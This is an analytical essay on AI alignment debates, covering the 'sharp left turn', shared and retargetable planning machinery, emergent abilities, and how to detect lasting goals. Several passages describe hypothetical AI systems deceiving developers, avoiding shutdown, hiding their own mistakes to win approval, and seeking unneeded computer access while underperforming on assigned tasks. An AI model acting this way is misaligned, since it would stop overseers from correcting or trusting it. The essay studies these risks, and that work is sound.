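1. To plan in an unfamiliar domain, a system needs a mechanism that can use any concept it forms, including one it has only just formed.
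2. The same mechanism serves every domain. An AI that could invent a new field of mathematics could therefore also work out how to deceive its developers.
3. Training builds the mechanism gradually, but it does little until the last parts are in place. From outside, the system's abilities seem to jump.

The third step resembles grokking, in which a network does badly on new examples of a task for a long time and then suddenly does well.

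The visible jump in capability may come some time after the mechanism forms. At first, the mechanism might run rarely, have little computation available, or be overridden by older heuristics. Similarly, humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Ruthenis doubts that such a delay in a model would help developers much, because experiments on it would mostly teach them about its heuristics. The delay could also be very short, since a model that already knew a great deal might need only a little training in pursuing goals to become far more capable than people.

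In 2023, Ruthenis thought that language models lacked the mechanism. If someone tells a model that a nonsense word equals −1, it can add the word to 3 and get 2, but on this view it is only filling a slot in a ready-made arithmetic module. A large tree of such modules could handle almost any prompt without creating a new one. As evidence, Ruthenis pointed to language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs.

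That evidence is out of date, since Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have solved two open problems in black-hole physics. If a tree of ready-made modules can solve such problems, original research doesn't require the special mechanism. If these models do have it, it formed without an obvious jump in their abilities, although Ruthenis could reply that the mechanism is still in its weak early stage.

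### A planner with the goal left open

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the expected transition a "sharp left turn". He thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so good capabilities form something like an "attractor well" that draws in systems that get close enough. The well doesn't determine a system's goal, though, and Soares sees no similar force pulling that goal towards what the developers want.

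Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many simulated games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from play. The training seems to work. Then the AI's abilities extend far beyond the games, and it starts to avoid being shut down, because a system that keeps running can reach almost any goal more easily. Soares means that the AI gains the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't, not that it rewrites itself.

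His argument relies on both sharing and retargetability, since the same way of thinking has to work in every domain and for any goal. Neither implies that the change will be sudden, because a system could slide slowly into the well where training tends to end up.

Soares acknowledges that people who doubt his argument will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He could change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He doesn't specify those levels in advance, so it is hard to say whether recent progress counts against his argument.

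### A binary property with gradual effects

Several readers of Ruthenis's post accepted the comparison with Turing-completeness but drew a different conclusion. One pointed out that ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without a comparable leap. Ruthenis replied that the threshold for intelligence requires a planning algorithm that can make good use of any new concept, which is more than Turing-completeness. Another reader noted that some programming languages can express any computation but are almost unusable. A mind could likewise cross the threshold and still need years to build useful tools.

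A third reader suggested thinking of intelligence as the sum of a geometric series:

$$a+ar+ar^2+\dots=\frac{a}{1-r}.$$

The sum is $2a$ when $r$ is 0.5, $5a$ when it is 0.8 and $10a$ when it is 0.9, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. Steady increases in $r$ therefore produce larger and larger gains in the sum, without requiring a new mechanism.

Planning may also emerge gradually because models learn it piece by piece. Hanna and Ameisen concluded this about Qwen-3, where planning for "an" grew gradually with model size. Even a planner that served every domain could improve in small steps, for instance by tracking one more constraint at a time.

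### Whether human evolution is a precedent

Soares's main example of a sudden jump is humans. Over a very long time, natural selection produced animals that could run or fly, and then humans built machines far faster than any of them.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for evolution. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learned survived them, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

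On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, but this mattered little until knowledge could accumulate. AI developers have no comparably large untapped source of improvement. They already use most of a model's computing budget for its learning, and each new leading model uses far more computation than the last.

Pope's explanation implies that if humans have a general planner, they had it before the jump and lacked something else. Ruthenis's remark about hunter-gatherers implies much the same. The human case is therefore weak evidence that a shared planner is enough to cause a sudden change.

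*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence. A commenter on Pope's post asked why farming societies made a second jump long after culture had begun.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes says Pope's explanation covers only one of three things progress requires. People have to produce and pass on ideas, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. Byrnes thinks AIs able to do all three could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

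Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AIs speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. Byrnes thinks this gives too much weight to data, because it takes good judgement to choose which experiments are worth doing and to work out what to learn from them. Any of these processes could speed up progress whether a system has one shared planner or hundreds of separate ones.

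### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers have also argued about sudden jumps in much simpler abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in smaller models.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to write $L$ digits and gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is roughly

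$$A=p^L.$$

For a five-digit answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3% to 59%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted errors instead of perfect answers. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

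Later studies found jumps that smoother scores don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on two sets of exam questions. This probability began to rise only after the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that had learned addition from different random starting weights. When tested on longer sums than they were trained on, the models fell into two clusters even under a continuous score.

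Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models at the moment their performance jumped. The models had 14 to 410 million weights, with each size trained from ten random starting points. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this rise varied a lot between runs, although larger models learned the task earlier on average.

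To do the task, a model needs one attention head that attends to the previous token and another that copies. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump on the version from just before it, they recovered most of the gain. This is a small example of Ruthenis's third step, since several parts had to be in place before any of them was much use. But the model gained the ability to continue a sequence, and nothing suggests that it had to gain other abilities at the same time.

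*In-Context Algebra* (2025) found a more mixed pattern in models that learn to solve algebra puzzles from facts in the prompt. The ability to copy a relevant fact appeared suddenly. Several other abilities then improved together gradually, apparently because they all built on copying. So a shared part can appear suddenly while the abilities that depend on it improve slowly.

*Mirage* also leaves open whether a jump in scores matters in practice. If a company asks an agent to move its accounts to a new system, a migration that fails at the fortieth step may be useless. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for long projects like this, so smooth progress inside a model could still have abrupt effects outside it.

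### Fifty steps in ten domains

The same formula can be used to test what sharing implies. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the model succeeds at each step with probability $p$. It then finishes the project with probability $p^{50}$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this model to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it falls to $s$:

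$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 96% | 13% | 17 steps |
| 97% | 22% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |

Suppose a model attempts 50-step projects in ten domains, such as programming, law and logistics, and has a 95% chance of completing each step correctly. Improving one part of its machinery raises that chance to 99% wherever the model uses that part.

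| What improves | Domains that rise to 61% | Average over the ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| A part that all ten share | 10 | 61% |
| A separate part in one domain | 1 | 13% |
| Separate parts in all ten, during the same training run | 10 | 61% |

If all ten domains share one planning component, improving it raises each domain by 53 percentage points. If each domain has its own, improving one raises the average by only about 5 points, and it takes ten such improvements to match the shared case. A shared component should therefore produce correlated gains, but these gains don't prove that the component is shared, because a larger model or better data could improve ten separate components at once.

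Sharing also doesn't determine how fast the gains come. If the shared part improved by one point a year, the chance of finishing would rise in all ten domains together, from 8% to 13%, 22%, 36% and then 61% over four years, and people would have plenty of time to notice. If the same improvement happened within a single training run, the next model released would seem to have crossed a threshold.

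The other ingredients also have to be in place. Suppose that success at each step requires a good decision from the shared planner, with probability $s$, and correct knowledge of the domain, with probability $k$. Then

$$P=(sk)^{50}.$$

In a domain where $k$ is 1, raising $s$ from 0.95 to 0.99 has the effect shown above. In a domain where $k$ is only 0.95, the same improvement in the planner raises the chance of finishing from 0.6% to 4.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the model later learned that domain well enough for $k$ to reach 1, its chance of finishing would rise from 4.7% to 61% with no change to the planner.

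Real models don't fit the formula exactly, because it assumes that each step is equally hard and that a model can't repair its mistakes. If a model with 95% success per step caught and fixed half its errors, it would finish 28% of 50-step projects instead of 8%. A checking routine shared by many subjects could therefore produce large correlated gains without a shared planner.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, told it which words to look up, and had it keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best non-reasoning model they compared made a mistake in over half its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers put errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Reasoning models avoided this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not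 manage four steps at once without writing out its reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100.

A model can suddenly start finishing much longer tasks because it carries out plans more reliably, even if its planning hasn't improved.

### Four kinds of machinery

Whether a planner is shared and whether it can accept a new target affect the risk differently. The table combines the two.

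| Planning machinery | Expected course of capability | Warning signs | Setting or misusing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and retargetable | Domains improve together, including for targets the system never trained on | Practice in one domain helps in others; one internal change redirects behaviour in several | One edit could set the goal everywhere, for developers or for someone who stole the weights |
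| Shared, with a fixed target | Domains improve together, as far as the work serves the target | The same unwanted aim appears in unrelated domains | Outsiders can't easily redirect it, but developers have to retrain it if the target is wrong |
| Separate and retargetable | Each domain improves on its own schedule | Each domain needs its own tests | Developers have to set every target, while a misuser may need to change only one |
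| Separate, with fixed targets | Progress is uneven, with failures on unfamiliar tasks | Each harmful ability needs its own tests | Developers have to find and retrain harmful routines one by one |

The first case would suit Wentworth's retargeting proposal best, and it would also make a stolen model most dangerous.

The second case, a planner with a fixed target, may be hard to recognise because the planner could still do what users ask when doing so served its target. An AI that always sought approval would write programs and plan trips on request. It would seem retargetable until a user wanted something that nobody would approve of, such as an honest account of the AI's own mistakes.

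In all four cases, people can misuse a model by asking it to do something harmful that it already knows how to do. Separate machinery doesn't prevent this, though it makes it less likely that progress at, say, writing software will quietly make the model better at planning a cyberattack on a power grid.

The best early warning of a sudden rise would come from measures that change before finished projects appear. Developers could track a model's success at single steps and the length of task it can complete, separately for each domain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking subsets of a test as well as the total, because combining easy and hard questions can create the appearance of a threshold.

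Ruthenis would object that behaviour can't reveal a weak general planner hidden among strong heuristics. A little evidence suggests that internal measurements could show an ability before behaviour does. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) followed a small network as it learned to answer two-step questions. At one point in training, an internal signal that depended on a question's content scored 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control, while the network still got only 2.5% of new questions right. The paper interprets this single observation narrowly. Using the method on a planner would also require knowing what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms as an open question.

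### A planner without a goal of its own

A route-finder that can plan a route to any address has no built-in destination. It plans when someone enters an address and stops when the driver arrives. Ruthenis similarly argues that every step of general reasoning needs an objective, but the objective can be different each time, and the mechanism doesn't require a lasting one.

A language model might negotiate for a buyer in one conversation and for a seller in the next. It could use the same planner in both, with opposite targets, and keep neither target afterwards. To have a lasting goal, it would need a mechanism that supplied a target without being asked and returned to it after other work.

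A system's long-term goal could be stored outside the network. A developer can write a goal in a file and have an agent reread it before every step. The system would start pursuing that goal once the developer set this up, with no change to its weights, and would stop if someone deleted the file. An abrupt rise in agency could therefore come from a change in how people use a model, without any threshold in training.

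A system can also have a lasting tendency without a planner. The maze agent that headed for the top right corner may have been an example. An agency threshold in the full sense would require both a capable planner and a stable goal in the same system, and these may develop at different times.

Soares and Ruthenis both expect capable systems to end up with goals of their own. Soares thinks the free parameter has to take some value and that training gives developers little control over which one. Ruthenis expects a general planner to reflect on the habits left by training and turn them into values, with unpredictable results. People sometimes do this when they reason their way out of a phobia or talk themselves into something they would normally find repugnant.

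A planner whose target changes with every request might never settle on one. Training that constantly changes the task could teach a model to take its target from the prompt and drop it afterwards. Training an agent on one long-running objective seems more likely to produce a stable goal. The outcome depends on what sets the target of the outermost search, which can't be inferred from the planner's generality.

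Even a temporary goal can give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent that has to finish a report by five o'clock, for example, can't do so if it is shut down at four. If it tried to avoid the shutdown, this would show that it could plan around an obstacle, but not that it wanted to survive once the report was done.

To look for a lasting goal, researchers could give a model many unrelated tasks and record any outcome it kept bringing about without being asked, such as gaining access to more computers. They should include tasks where the extra access slows the work down, because a planner with only a temporary goal would also seek access wherever it helped. They should clear the model's notes between tasks. If the model still did worse at its assigned work in order to gain access it didn't need, and found new ways to gain it when researchers blocked the usual ones, the goal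 would probably be in the network itself.
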